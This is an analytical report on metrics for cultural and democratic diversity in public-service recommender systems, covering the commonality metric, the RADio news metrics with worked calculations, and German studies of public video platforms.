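The main finding in 2022 was that more accurate recommender systems tended to have lower commonality. For films, the correlation (τ) between commonality and NDCG, a standard measure of accuracy, was −0.45, which means that the more accurate system had the lower commonality in about 72% of pairs. The team warned that a platform choosing its systems for accuracy would compromise cultural citizenship. The older diversity metric, α-NDCG, behaved in much the same way, probably because it gives credit only for items that the user liked. Two fairness metrics had weak positive correlations with commonality (0.23 and 0.11), neither statistically significant.

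A year later, the conflict between accuracy and commonality for films had shrunk. The films, users and categories were the same, so the likeliest cause is the switch from the average to Borda's method. If so, much of the 2022 result came from the few small categories that dominated the average. For books, accuracy and commonality were almost unrelated, and for music the more accurate systems tended to score higher on commonality. The music test had only 12 systems, including a random list and a list of the most popular tracks, so a few extreme systems could account for much of the correlation. Ferraro and colleagues still concluded in 2023 that accurate algorithms under-perform on commonality. Their film results support this only weakly, and their music results suggest the opposite.

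The fairness metrics did not correlate consistently with commonality. One of them, which measures absolute differences from equal exposure, had a correlation of 0.61 for music and −0.65 for books.

EILD is a bigger problem for the claim that commonality is new. It measures how much the items on a user's list differ in genre, averaged over users, and it agreed with commonality on roughly 93% of pairs of systems for music and about 87% for films. The 2023 paper's introduction describes the new metric as "not correlated with existing metrics", which its own results for EILD and EPD contradict. The team acknowledges these correlations later in the paper, but replies that they vary between domains and are far from perfect, and that EILD captures exposure on average whereas commonality captures it for everyone at once. The mathematical difference is real, but a platform that chose among these systems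 by EILD would mostly have made the same choices. Commonality should be most useful where an average hides neglected users, and the experiments don't isolate those cases.

### Why a random list beat a good one

The most accurate film system in 2022 was Bayesian personalised ranking, a widely used personalisation method, but its average commonality was very low. A random ordering of the catalogue was the least accurate system and had much higher commonality. Singular value decomposition, another personalisation method, had the highest average commonality but was less accurate than Bayesian personalised ranking.

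Part of the explanation is that personalisation usually ranks a less popular film high for a few people and very low for everyone else. Suppose a category contains a single film. One platform puts it at rank 1 for Ana and rank 101 for Ben. Ana's familiarity is 1 and Ben's is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 0.00003, so the commonality, which is the product of the two, is also about 0.00003. Another platform puts the film at rank 30 for both of them. Each then has a familiarity of 0.047, and the commonality is 0.0022, about 80 times higher. But Ana is certain to see the film on the first platform, while there is only a 9% chance that at least one of them sees it on the second.

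The random list does well partly because of how personalisation works and partly because of a quirk in the metric, which can rank a system above others even if it serves everyone equally badly. The result is therefore not a reason for broadcasters to recommend films at random. Comparisons between systems also need a minimum standard, such as requiring that half of all users have at least a 50% chance of seeing one film from the category.

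The team also compared three of the systems category by category. A list of the most popular films, identical for everyone, had the highest commonality for female directors. The MovieLens catalogue includes *Big*, *Sleepless in Seattle* and *Clueless*, all directed by women, so a list of hits can score well on that category without showing anyone an unfamiliar kind of film. Such a list is also the simplest way to give everyone something in common, though engineers usually regard popularity as a bias to correct.

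### Missing labels and smaller samples

To simulate the incomplete labels of real catalogues, the team removed more and more category labels and checked whether commonality still ranked the systems in the same order. The order changed only slightly, because every system lost the same information. Most of the fairness, diversity and novelty metrics were much less stable. Commonality also gave consistent results when the team used a random subset of users, or reduced the number of labelled items in the largest category or in every category.

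These tests are encouraging, but gaps in a broadcaster's labels are unlikely to be random. An old documentary from a regional studio probably has worse labels than a new drama, yet the documentary is the kind of programme editors would want to promote. If labels are missing mostly from such programmes, the metric won't count a system's promotion of them.

### Mixing promoted works into personal lists

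Ferraro and colleagues also tried to raise commonality without building a new recommender. For each user, they took an existing personalised ranking and made a second list of promoted works by picking from each category in turn, following the order of the user's own ranking. A work in several categories counted for all of them in that round, so a West African film by a woman would cover at least two. They then filled each slot on the page from the personalised list with probability p, and otherwise from the promoted list.

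Suppose p is 0.8, there is only one category, it contains four films, and a user's own list would never have reached any of them. On average, one slot in five then goes to the category, and the user's expected familiarity with it rises from about zero to 0.41. If ten categories share those slots, the first film from the tenth category appears at about rank 50, where hardly anyone will see it.

In the film test, commonality rose as p fell, and accuracy declined gradually. Systems that started out more accurate mostly stayed more accurate at each level of commonality. The team presents the method as a proof of concept and expects more sophisticated algorithms to do better.

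The loss in recommendation quality and the gain in commonality are both uncertain. NDCG counts a recommendation as a success only if the user had already rated the item highly, so a Senegalese film that a user would have loved but never came across counts as a failure. This exaggerates the loss from promotion. The gain may be exaggerated too, because the browsing model assumes that people keep scrolling at the same rate whatever appears on the page. In practice, some users would leave after three films that didn't interest them, and others would learn to skip the promoted ones. Only a test with real users could show how large either effect is.

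### What the score leaves out

Two people can raise commonality without having seen any of the same works. Suppose Ana's page opens with two of the four West African films and Ben's opens with the other two. Each has a familiarity of (1 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.475, and the commonality is 0.226. It would also be 0.226 if both pages opened with the same two films, but in that case Ana and Ben would have a film to talk about. The difference matters for Born's argument that a plural society needs common experience, because commonality measures shared familiarity with a category, which is weaker than experience of the same works.

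A second measure, the average overlap between pairs of users, would show the difference. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a simulation study, takes the simple overlap measure used in collaborative filtering and averages it over all pairs of users. With the opening pair of films, Ana and Ben would score 1 if their pages matched and 0 if they didn't. The film dataset has about 18 million pairs of users, which a computer can easily handle. Because this measure ignores categories, it would also be 1 if everyone watched the same Hollywood hit, so a broadcaster would need to use it alongside commonality. News researchers have a related measure called fragmentation, which compares the stories that pairs of users receive.

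One neglected user can also reduce a platform's commonality to zero. Consider a platform with 1,000 users, 999 of whom have a familiarity of 0.8. The last user's list has no films from the category, so the product of all the familiarities is zero. On a rival platform, everyone has a familiarity of 0.01, and the commonality is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. The rival scores higher, although almost all of its users are worse off. Ferraro and colleagues describe their approach as "very conservative" and argue that it discourages systematic neglect. But on a real service the last user might be a child's profile or an abandoned account. Reporting the average familiarity of the worst-served tenth of users would keep the emphasis on neglected people without one account reducing the score to zero. That average would be about 0.79 on the first platform and 0.01 on the second.

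The metric assumes that all users start with the same background and look at exactly one list. A Frisian speaker who has seen every Frisian documentary on a Dutch platform is therefore treated as unfamiliar with them, and showing them to her again counts towards the platform's score. Ferraro and colleagues recognise that repeated exposure could tire people with niche interests. They suggest replacing their familiarity model with one that considers what users have already seen, but that would require viewing records, which the current version doesn't need.

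The formula also creates a perverse incentive, because recall depends on the size of the catalogue. In the first example, Ana's familiarity was 0.4525 with two of four West African films near the top of her list. If the platform deleted the other two films, her familiarity would double to 0.905. A broadcaster could therefore improve its commonality by buying fewer of the works it is supposed to promote. The team lists the catalogue as a topic for future research. In the meantime, a platform could publish the number of works in each category next to the score.

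The most serious limit is that no outside measure confirms that the metric works. Engineers can check a prediction of what people will like against what they later choose, and a commercial platform can check clicks against subscriptions. Ferraro and colleagues write that they have no "latent or delayed quantity" for validating commonality, so the case for the metric has to rest more on conceptual analysis. That analysis is careful, but it can't establish that a user who scrolls past the posters of two West African films is 45% familiar with West African cinema, or familiar with it in any sense that matters for citizenship.

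Burke and colleagues set a stricter standard for recommender metrics. They want the people whose goals a metric represents, or a relevant subset of them, to confirm that it does represent those goals and can tell good results from bad ones. For commonality, researchers could show lists from a high-scoring and a low-scoring system to members of a West African film society and a sample of ordinary users, and ask which lists give the films a fair chance of finding an audience. Burke and colleagues also prefer metrics that people can interpret. A score of 10⁻⁶⁰⁴⁰ is plainly not interpretable, and the geometric mean would be easier to understand.

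Even if everyone watches the same film, they may not know that others are watching it. For the social theorist Michael Warner, the members of a public are aware that others are watching or listening to the same thing, and that awareness gives them something to discuss. Viewers of a national broadcast knew that their neighbours could be watching, but someone who finds a film on a personalised page has no reason to think that others have been shown it too. Two of the metric's designers have acknowledged that commonality doesn't capture this awareness and that the design of the interface may limit what any algorithm can achieve. A label such as "everyone in the country has this on their page tonight" might do more to create a shared public than a higher commonality score.

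### Who picks the categories?

Ferraro and colleagues want human editors to choose what a platform promotes. A 2018 paper that Diaz co-wrote used a statistical method to select under-represented categories, but the team rejects that approach here because neglected items don't necessarily enrich a culture. For example, a recommender may rarely show old golf instruction videos, but nobody's cultural citizenship depends on giving them wider exposure.

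The first problem with relying on editors is whose taste they represent. Ferraro and colleagues answer with the idea of a "value community", a group of people, such as lovers of Nigerian cinema, who share an interest in a genre or a kind of work. Members have varying degrees of expertise and roughly agree on what is good, though they argue about it constantly. Editors are supposed to convey these communities' judgments, draw on their knowledge and answer to them. As the judgments change, editors should update their categories.

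This is better than a lone gatekeeper, but it is still open to the charge of paternalism, because a value community consists of enthusiasts and the metric covers everyone. Fans of Nigerian cinema are well placed to say which Nigerian films are worth seeing, but they have no special authority to decide that every viewer in Germany should see them. That decision belongs to the public as a whole or to whoever acts for it. The team also doesn't say how a community would overrule an editor who ignored it, or what happens when two communities want the same slots.

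Public broadcasters have long made such choices without a metric. In the later 1990s the BBC had to justify running a pop station, Radio 1, when there were plenty of commercial stations. Its managers adopted a policy of "New Music First", promoting new artists that commercial radio would not take a risk on. They used market research but didn't let it determine the policy. Listeners who disliked the result could complain or switch stations. An editor who chooses categories for a recommender makes the same kind of decision, but much less visibly, since users see only their own page. Publishing the categories and the reasons for them would at least let people argue about the choice.

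The second problem is that categories can reduce people to fixed identities. Miller's question of whether people can refuse the group that others put them in applies to film-makers as well as viewers. A director may not want an algorithm to promote her because she is a woman. The team cites writing that warns against such categorisation and hopes that editors in contact with living communities will avoid rigid labels. Its experiments couldn't test that hope, because the researchers stood in for the editors and used the labels in the datasets.

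How useful those labels are depends on the setting. "Films in languages other than English" might be a sensible category of neglected work on an American website, but on Swedish television it would include almost every domestic production. Sami films, which a Swedish editor might want to promote, had no category of their own. The categories also mostly describe who made a work and where, and the team accepts that diverse makers don't guarantee diverse content.

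Editors can also raise a score without improving anything, by keeping categories small or filling them with popular works. A category of four well-known films by women would give a broadcaster a high score with little effort. An auditor who sees only the commonality score couldn't detect this, so the list of works in each category also needs to be public.

### Trials with the BBC

CORDIS's *Music and Artificial Intelligence*, a European Commission report on Born's research programme from April 2023 to September 2024, describes the project's later collaborations with the BBC and Radio Canada to test commonality on their recommender systems. In a subsequent interview, *Examining the influence of AI on music*, Born said the researchers had spent a year applying the metric to the BBC's historical audience data and "the evidence is that it works".

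They looked at *Americast*, a current affairs programme about American politics that conventional algorithms steer towards certain demographic groups, and the Proms, the BBC's summer festival of classical music, whose audience has tended to be older and better off. Editorial pinning, in which an editor fixes an item on everyone's page, brought audiences together. According to Born, all six of the demographic groups the BBC treats as its core audience converged on *Americast*, and pinning would bring more young people and people from lower socioeconomic groups to the Proms.

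The interview includes no figures, so readers can't tell how large these effects were. Pinning also raises commonality almost by definition. If a category contains one programme and an editor puts it first on every page, every user's familiarity is 1 and so is the product. It remains unclear whether the people who saw the programme listened to it. Historical data can answer that if the BBC pinned some episodes at the time and recorded who played them. Otherwise the result depends on a model of how people would have responded.

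Comparing six groups is still more practical than comparing millions of individuals. An abandoned account can't reduce a whole group's score to zero, and a broadcaster's board can understand "every age group heard this". But the comparison hides neglected people within each group, and somebody has to choose the groups.

The CORDIS report also anticipates adapting commonality to news. The categories would be harder to maintain for news than for a film archive, because stories change daily and a topic label such as "migration" doesn't show whose views an article contains.

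## The RADio metrics for news recommendations

Researchers at the University of Amsterdam have developed five measures of normative diversity in news recommendations that go beyond topic labels. Normative diversity is defined by a stated theory of what democracy needs, not by variety alone. Computer scientists usually measure only variety, for example with the EILD metric, which compares the items on a list with one another. A page with a recipe, a football report and a celebrity interview would score well on EILD even if it left out a general election.

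### Four models of democracy

In a 2019 article, Natali Helberger argued that a good news recommender looks different under different theories of democracy, and described four of them. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020), which Helberger co-wrote, explains what each theory implies.

Under the liberal model, citizens know best what they need, so the recommender should follow each reader's interests and preferred style. It should still cover prominent issues at times such as elections. Otherwise, readers may see mostly celebrity news and cat videos if that is their own choice.

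In the participatory model, citizens should play an active part in their community, so they can't ignore politics. The recommender should show them what they need to know, at a level of difficulty that suits them. Readers may see different articles, but on the same topics, and viewpoints that are more common in society should get more space.

In the deliberative model, democracy is a process of comparing arguments, so a recommender should focus on the main issues of the day, give competing viewpoints equal space and prefer an impartial tone. Supporters of the critical model reply that calm debate hides inequality and excludes people who don't speak like the educated middle class. Their recommender would promote marginalised voices and leave room for emotional and provocative writing.

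### Five measures

The 2020 team turned these expectations into five measures, known as the DART metrics.

**Calibration** compares the recommended articles with the reader's own history, by topic and by difficulty. A liberal recommender should match the reader on both, while a participatory one should match the difficulty but go beyond the reader's usual topics.

**Fragmentation** measures how much the news stories recommended to different readers differ. A story is a set of articles about the same event, so two readers can get the same story through different articles. High fragmentation is acceptable under the liberal model, where readers specialise, but the participatory and deliberative models depend on a common agenda.

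**Activation** compares the emotional strength of the recommended articles with that of all the articles the system could have chosen. Sentiment software scores each text from very negative to very positive, and the metric ignores the sign, so an angry article and an equally strong joyful one count the same. The team assumes that emotional articles stir readers to act, which other researchers have since tested in experiments with readers.

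**Representation** compares the mix of political viewpoints in the recommendations with the mix in the available articles. Software can't yet extract opinions reliably, so RADio uses the politicians and parties named in an article as a proxy for its viewpoints. **Alternative voices** makes the same comparison for people from minority groups, whatever their opinions.

The table shows the direction that fits each model. "High" means the recommendations differ a lot from whatever the metric compares them with, and a dash means the team set no target.

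| Measure | Compared with | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, topic | The reader's history | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration, difficulty | The reader's history | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | Other readers' recommendations | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | Available articles | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | Available articles | – | Proportional | Equal | Inverse |
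| Alternative voices | Available articles | – | Medium | – | High |

### Calculating representation

The 2020 formulas had different scales. Activation ran from −1 to 1, calibration from zero to infinity, and alternative voices was a ratio in which 1 meant balance. Only fragmentation accounted for the order of the articles. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022), short for "rank-aware divergence metrics", replaced them all with a single calculation that gives a score from 0 to 1. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024) published an extended version, *RADio\**.

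The calculation has three steps. The first describes the recommendations and whatever they are compared with, each as a set of shares that add up to 1. The second weights the recommendations by position, so an article at rank 1 counts fully, one at rank 2 counts half, one at rank 3 a third, and so on. The third measures the distance between the two sets of shares.

Suppose half of the available articles mention party A, a quarter mention party B and a quarter mention party C. A reader's page has four articles, which mention A, A, B and C in that order. If every place on the page counts equally, the page matches the available articles exactly. If the places are instead weighted 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25, party A has 1.5 of the total 2.08, or 72%.

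| Party | Available articles (p) | Recommended, weighted (q) | Midpoint (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.205 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.185 |

The distance is the square root of a quantity called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each set of shares is from the midpoint between them:

distance = √( ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m) )

The two sums are about 0.037 and 0.040. Their average is 0.038, and the square root of that, 0.20, is the score. The score ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the two sets have no party in common.

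That result suits the participatory model, which calls for proportional shares. The 2020 paper sets different targets for the other models. Under the deliberative model, each party should get a third. Under the critical model, the shares should be inverted, and one simple way of doing this gives A 20% and the other two 40% each. The distances from all three targets are below, along with those for a page with the same four articles in a different order.

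| Order on the page | Proportional target | Equal target | Inverse target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, C | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| B, C, A, A | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The first page is slightly better under the participatory model and much worse under the other two, although both contain exactly the same journalism.

### A distance without a direction

The simplified metric in the later papers no longer always distinguishes pages that fit the critical model from pages that don't. In the example, a page that mentioned only party A would be at a distance of 0.56 from the available articles, and so would a page that left A out and gave B and C half the weight each. The first page is the opposite of what the critical model calls for, and the second is close to it.

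The 2020 paper avoided this problem by changing the target so that a score near zero was good under every model, and warned that maximising the divergence wasn't enough. But both RADio papers treat high representation and alternative voices scores as what a critical recommender needs. *D-RDW* (2025), a paper by other researchers that presents an algorithm for diversifying news, similarly aims for large divergence from a Danish dataset because the articles in it don't mention the parties equally. But a large divergence doesn't show that the neglected parties gained mentions.

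Activation has the same problem. The original score was negative when the recommendations were calmer than the available articles and positive when they were more emotional. In RADio, a low score means only that the recommendations match the available articles in tone. If all the available articles are highly emotional, a highly emotional page gets the low score considered desirable under the deliberative model.

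### Fragmentation between two readers

Suppose Ana's news page has articles on the budget vote, the coalition talks and a new asylum law, in that order. Ben's page has the asylum law, a mayor's resignation and a pension reform. The three places on each page have weights of 55%, 27% and 18%. The two pages share only the asylum law, which has 18% of the weight on Ana's page and 55% on Ben's. The same formula gives a distance of 0.84 between the two pages.

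If the asylum law story came first on both pages, the distance would fall to 0.67. It would be 1 if the pages had no story in common, and 0 if they had the same three stories in the same order, even if Ana's articles came from one newspaper and Ben's from another.

A count of shared categories would not capture this. All six articles are about politics, so Ana and Ben have identical pages by category, yet they would have only one event to talk about. Commonality has the same limitation. Fragmentation is therefore closer to the common experience that Born considers necessary, although it too measures only exposure.

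Like other measures of overlap, it ignores what the shared stories are about. The average can also hide divisions. If 1,000 readers are split into two camps of 500, and everyone within a camp sees the same stories but the camps have none in common, the average over all pairs is about 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if every pair of readers overlapped moderately. A broadcaster worried about polarisation needs to tell these cases apart, and could do so by publishing the spread of the scores as well as the average.

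Comparing every pair of readers is impractical for a large service, because a million readers form about 500 billion pairs. RADio compares randomly chosen pairs instead.

### Results on MSN News

The team tested RADio on MIND, a public Microsoft dataset of clicks by a million MSN News users over six weeks in late 2019. They evaluated four neural recommenders, machine-learning models trained here to predict clicks, alongside a list of the most-clicked articles and a random selection. The table shows two of the neural recommenders, and the other two had similar scores.

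| System | Calibration, topic | Fragmentation | Activation | Representation | Alternative voices | Accuracy (NDCG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRMS (neural) | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| LSTUR (neural) | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Most popular | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.29 |

The neural systems were more accurate and matched readers' usual topics more closely, as expected from their training. Fragmentation was high for every system, even the most-popular list, which in principle gives everyone the same articles. This is probably because each system could only reorder the articles that MSN had originally shown a user at a given moment, and these differed from user to user.

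The random selection had the highest divergence on every measure. This is odd for activation, representation and alternative voices, because a random draw should resemble the articles it comes from, apart from chance differences. The gap may come partly from the set-up, since the team made its random selection at a later stage than the other lists.

The 2022 paper used these results to advise an imaginary public broadcaster that follows the participatory model, and concluded that the neural systems would suit it because their fragmentation and activation were low. But their fragmentation was around 0.9, which is low only compared with the random selection. In the paper's own overview, the participatory model also calls for medium activation and for topics beyond the reader's history, and the neural systems did worst on the latter. The 2024 version instead uses the example of an organisation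 that wants to help readers find topics they already like, which fits the results much better.

For comparison, the 2024 team calculated the usual variety measure. All four neural systems scored between 0.98 and 0.99, close to the maximum, because almost any two news articles use different words. The measure therefore can't help an editor choose between these systems.

### Design choices that change the score

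RADio scores depend on seemingly minor decisions. For the same articles and readers in MIND, the average calibration score was about 0.6 with broad categories, such as sport, and about 0.8 with subcategories, such as baseball. Adding each reader's past recommendations to the current ones lowered the score over time, partly because a longer list covers more categories.

The choice of days also affects the results. Sport accounted for 12.5% of clicks in the six days of training data and 24.6% on the single validation day. A broadcaster that measured its recommender only on the day of a cup final could draw the wrong conclusion about it.

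To measure distance, the team prefers the Jensen–Shannon divergence to the older Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit and can be dominated by a few extreme cases. The 2024 paper states that both rank the systems in the same order. Its figures mostly support this, but the most-popular list has the third-lowest representation score on one measure and the lowest on the other. Differences as small as those in the results table are therefore weak grounds for choosing one system over another.

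No version of the formula accounts for some categories being closer than others, so replacing a moderate left-wing party with another moderate left-wing party counts as much as replacing it with one on the far right. Three of the five measures compare the recommendations with the available articles, so they can't detect when a newsroom ignores a group altogether. Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest using an external benchmark, such as the output of other media or the parties' shares of political office.

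### What public datasets lack

MIND includes categories and clicks, but it doesn't record which event an article covers, whose views it presents or how emotional it is. The team had to download the articles and infer these details with software. To find minority voices, it looked for people named in the text who had no Wikipedia page. This rule would count an unknown local businessman as a minority voice, but not a famous politician from an ethnic minority. The team calls the method "largely oversimplified". Nobody had labelled the articles by hand, so the team couldn't measure how often its software was wrong.

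An article may name someone from a minority only to attack them, so even perfect identification wouldn't establish what a mention means. Vrijenhoek and colleagues wanted later work to distinguish people who speak in an article from people whom others only talk about.

MIND also contains a lot of sport, lifestyle and entertainment, whereas the measures are mostly relevant to hard news. *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations* (Vrijenhoek, 2026), a doctoral thesis, examines the four most widely used datasets: MIND, Adressa, Globo and EB-NeRD. All of them come from commercial outlets and cover short periods, and none includes the weeks around a national election. The four democratic models would differ most visibly in those weeks, since even a liberal recommender is supposed to inform everyone then. A public broadcaster that wants to know how an algorithm performs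 during a campaign would have to use its own records.

### Media frames as a substitute for viewpoints

Since viewpoints are hard to extract, some researchers have turned to frames, the angles from which articles tell a story. A report on immigration might be about jobs, crime or fairness. Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025), in *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, used software to assign each article one of 15 frames. They then added an adjustable setting to a recommender so that it could favour either frames the reader had often seen or frames the reader hadn't.

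They tested it on a Brazilian dataset and on EB-NeRD, from the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet. On the Brazilian data, the strongest diversification raised the distance between the recommended frames and the reader's usual ones from 0.69 to 0.78. It also made the recommendations much less accurate. The chance that the system ranked an article the reader had clicked above one they hadn't fell from 78% to 67%. On the Danish data, a moderate setting raised the distance from 0.63 to 0.67, and that chance fell only from 61% to 60%.

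The average number of frames completely new to a reader rose to 1.8 in Brazil but only to 0.2 in Denmark. The Danish figure was low because readers there had already seen about 12 of the 15 frames.

The frame labels are the weakest part of the study. The software was right about 67% of the time on American articles like those it had learned from, and 53% of the time on a set of Portuguese ones. It did especially badly on abstract frames such as morality, fairness and quality of life, but it labelled half of the Danish articles as about morality or fairness and more than a quarter of the Brazilian ones as about quality of life. Some of the measured diversity may therefore come from labelling errors. Frames also don't show which side an article takes, since an article about immigration and jobs can be for or against immigration.

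Dattawad and colleagues mostly treat higher divergence as better but acknowledge that this depends on an organisation's goals. The caveat matters because, in their Danish results, the distance between the recommended frames and those of the whole dataset was greatest, at 0.74, at maximum personalisation.

Papers have also started to use the names of the measures differently. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) uses "alternative voices" for the difference between the recommended frames and the reader's history, which Dattawad and colleagues call calibration. That version of the score does not involve minorities or weighting by rank. Two broadcasters could therefore publish alternative voices scores that measure different things, so each score has to be published with its definition.

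### What Dutch practitioners mean by diversity

For *Diversity of What?*, Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 people who work on recommenders at three Dutch public organisations about what they wanted from diversity. The interviews took place between December 2022 and March 2023, with six people from a broadcaster, four from a library and two from a news organisation. Each person also received 15 items from their organisation's field and picked a diverse set of five while thinking aloud.

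All but one of them mentioned balancing topics or genres, a kind of variety that computer scientists already measure. Most also mentioned differences between people, such as ethnicity, culture and gender. Their other ideas differed. At the news organisation, diversity was mainly a matter of how journalists choose and report stories, and the recommender didn't include it explicitly. Library staff wanted to compensate for a catalogue dominated by white American men. The broadcaster wanted viewers to recognise themselves and also to encounter people unlike themselves. One employee there said colleagues tended to mix up two meanings of diversity: giving people different recommendations, and showing one topic from several perspectives.

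Several of these ideas fit RADio. Some interviewees wanted to reflect the world, for example by representing parties according to their size in government, which corresponds to the proportional target. Others wanted to counter existing power structures, which corresponds to the inverse target. RADio doesn't capture some interviewees' preference for single items that contain many perspectives, such as a political programme with guests from most major parties. It adds up party mentions across the whole list, so four balanced debates and four one-sided interviews with different parties could get the same representation score. A viewer who watched only one item would hear from several parties in the first case and one in the second.

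The interviewees were mostly white men, as the researchers point out, and the 15 items influenced what people were likely to mention. Only two people came from the news organisation, so the study can't show what people across Dutch public media think. Still, twelve people in similar jobs didn't share one definition that a metric could simply use.

### Who chooses the model?

A news page might open with an angry first-person article by an asylum seeker, followed by two pieces on little-known activists. Under the critical model, this is a good page. Under the deliberative model, it is too emotional and lacks opposing views, and under the liberal model, its quality depends on whether the reader cares about asylum. These judgments come from different ideas of what citizens owe one another, so no calculation can decide between them.

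Vrijenhoek and colleagues reply that none of the models is inherently better, so each media organisation should choose one that fits its mission and discuss the choice with its editors. A metric's developers should also explain how it works and how people should and shouldn't interpret it. By 2024 the advice had become more flexible. Technical, editorial, business and management staff should first agree on the recommender's purpose. They should then decide which feature to measure, what to compare it with and whether the difference should be large or small. Vrijenhoek and colleagues warn that empty metrics could otherwise serve as "ethics-washing". Ekstra Bladet has tried a similar process. According to Vrijenhoek, its technical, editorial and business teams designed their own metrics with the researchers in four two-hour workshops.

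This answer is convincing for a privately owned newspaper, whose readers can go elsewhere, but less complete for a public broadcaster, which everyone pays for and whose remit already narrows the options. A purely liberal recommender would be hard to reconcile with a duty of social cohesion, and inverse representation of political parties with a duty of impartiality. The literature doesn't settle on one model for public media either. The 2020 paper connects many broadcasters' missions with the deliberative model, while Helberger suggested that public media could partly serve the critical model because commercial companies are less likely to. If the choice of model affects which parties get prominence, the people who fund the broadcaster have a claim to take part in it, for example through the citizens' assemblies that one of Fuchs's respondents proposed.

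Choosing a model openly before calculating anything also keeps the broadcaster from picking the one that gives the best result. In the example with three parties, the page that put party A first was 0.20, 0.34 or 0.46 away from its target, depending on the model. A broadcaster that calculated all three first could publish only the 0.20 and describe itself as participatory.

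## Two studies of recommendations on German public video platforms

In Germany, a researcher can judge a public broadcaster's recommender against the law instead of choosing a model of democracy as the standard. The Interstate Media Treaty (Medienstaatsvertrag), an agreement between the sixteen federal states, sets the remit of ARD, ZDF and the national radio broadcaster Deutschlandradio. Since July 2023 it has included a rule about recommender systems. Two studies published in 2025 measured what such systems show people on German public video platforms.

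### The legal yardstick

Section 26 of the treaty tasks the broadcasters with acting as a "medium and factor" in the free formation of individual and public opinion, and so with meeting society's democratic, social and cultural needs. Their output has to serve culture, education, information and advice. Entertainment is also part of the remit if it fits a public-service profile. The official explanation of the 2023 amendment is in the *Ratifizierung des Dritten Staatsvertrags zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2023) of the Bremische Bürgerschaft, Bremen's state parliament. Under this explanation, broadcasters may still offer programmes that only entertain, but their public-service profile has to show in those programmes too. They define the profile themselves.

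Under the treaty, the full breadth of the remit should be noticeable on the "first selection level" of the broadcasters' own portals, roughly the page that users see first. According to the treaty's explanation, the reason for this rule is that it increasingly matters how easily people can find individual programmes. The explanation adds that the breadth concerns the functions of the output and not every possible subject, so a portal for sport or for children remains legal. The treaty doesn't set any percentages, so it is unclear whether a portal with a single opera far down the page would comply.

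The rule on recommenders was in section 30(4). In Freistaat Sachsen's *Dritter Staatsvertrag zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge*, the text of the amendment, any recommender systems that the broadcasters use online should allow an open process of opinion formation and a broad discourse. The German verb is *sollen*, "should", which is weaker in a statute than "must". Viewers couldn't enforce the rule in court either, because under the amendment this part of the treaty serves only the public interest and gives third parties no rights.

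The rule has moved to section 30f(2) in the version in force since December 2025, which the Bavarian media regulator BLM has published. That section covers a technical platform that ARD, ZDF and Deutschlandradio are to share. The discourse should now also serve the common good, and the systems should use little personal data.

A recommender can "allow" a broad discourse even if nobody clicks on the programmes that offer it, so checking what the system shows might be enough to establish compliance. Luxembourg's wording is more demanding. The government's agreement with the public radio station 100,7, quoted in *Empfehlungsalgorithmen und Öffentlich-rechtliche Medien* (Börnchen, Mein and Pause, 2025), requires that recommendation algorithms not hold back "pluralisme réceptionné", pluralism as the audience receives it. To check that, the station would need to know what people listened to.

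### A catalogue of news and a page of entertainment

*Let Me Entertain You* (de Zoeten, Hauck and colleagues, 2025) analyses 2022 data from one of the largest German public broadcasters, whose platform it doesn't name. The recommender rule and the first-page rule took effect a year later, so the results can't show a breach of either.

The broadcaster supplied its catalogue, the personalised recommendations and clicks for 15 days, and total playback times for two months, but not the editors' picks. The team wrote a script to extract these from pages saved in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, and match them to the catalogue. This worked because every user saw the same editors' picks. The archive had complete data for only 11 of the 15 days.

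The team gave each programme one category from the remit. It left out children's programmes, because their topics were unclear from the descriptions, and advice, which received less than 1% of both clicks and recommendations.

| Share of | Education | Information | Culture | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos in the catalogue | 24% | 42% | 16% | 18% |
| Running time of the catalogue | 27% | 22% | 20% | 31% |
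| Editors' picks | 16% | 6% | 8% | 69% |
| Personalised picks | 43% | 3% | 6% | 47% |
| All clicks | 11% | 8% | 9% | 72% |
| Playback time | 10% | 2% | 6% | 82% |

Entertainment made up 18% of the videos but 69% of the editors' picks. It made up 47% of the personalised picks, and education made up almost as much.

Information, the more surprising category, had the most videos but almost disappeared from both kinds of recommendation. On television in 2022, information made up 35% of the output of ARD's main channel and 33% of ZDF's, while entertainment made up 57% and 54%. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from another study, which used its own classification and didn't report culture. Still, the television channels had about the same share of entertainment as the online recommendations and at least five times the share of information. The ten broadcasters that Johnson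 and colleagues studied divided their output in much the same way. German broadcasters also run separate news sites and apps, so people may go there for news, but anyone who relied on the video platform's recommendations would have seen very little of it.

### The catalogue as a baseline

De Zoeten and colleagues call recommendations unbiased if their mix of categories matches the catalogue's, and more biased the further they depart from it. They don't give a formula for the distance, but one simple measure is the share of recommendations that would have to change category to match the catalogue. That share is roughly half by number of videos for both the editors and the algorithm. By running time, it is almost 40% for the editors and about a third for the algorithm.

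Overall, the two were similarly far from the catalogue. The team suggests that platforms test using more algorithmic recommendations, because these might reduce the bias towards entertainment. The figures support that, but the change would also cut the share of information from 6% to 3%.

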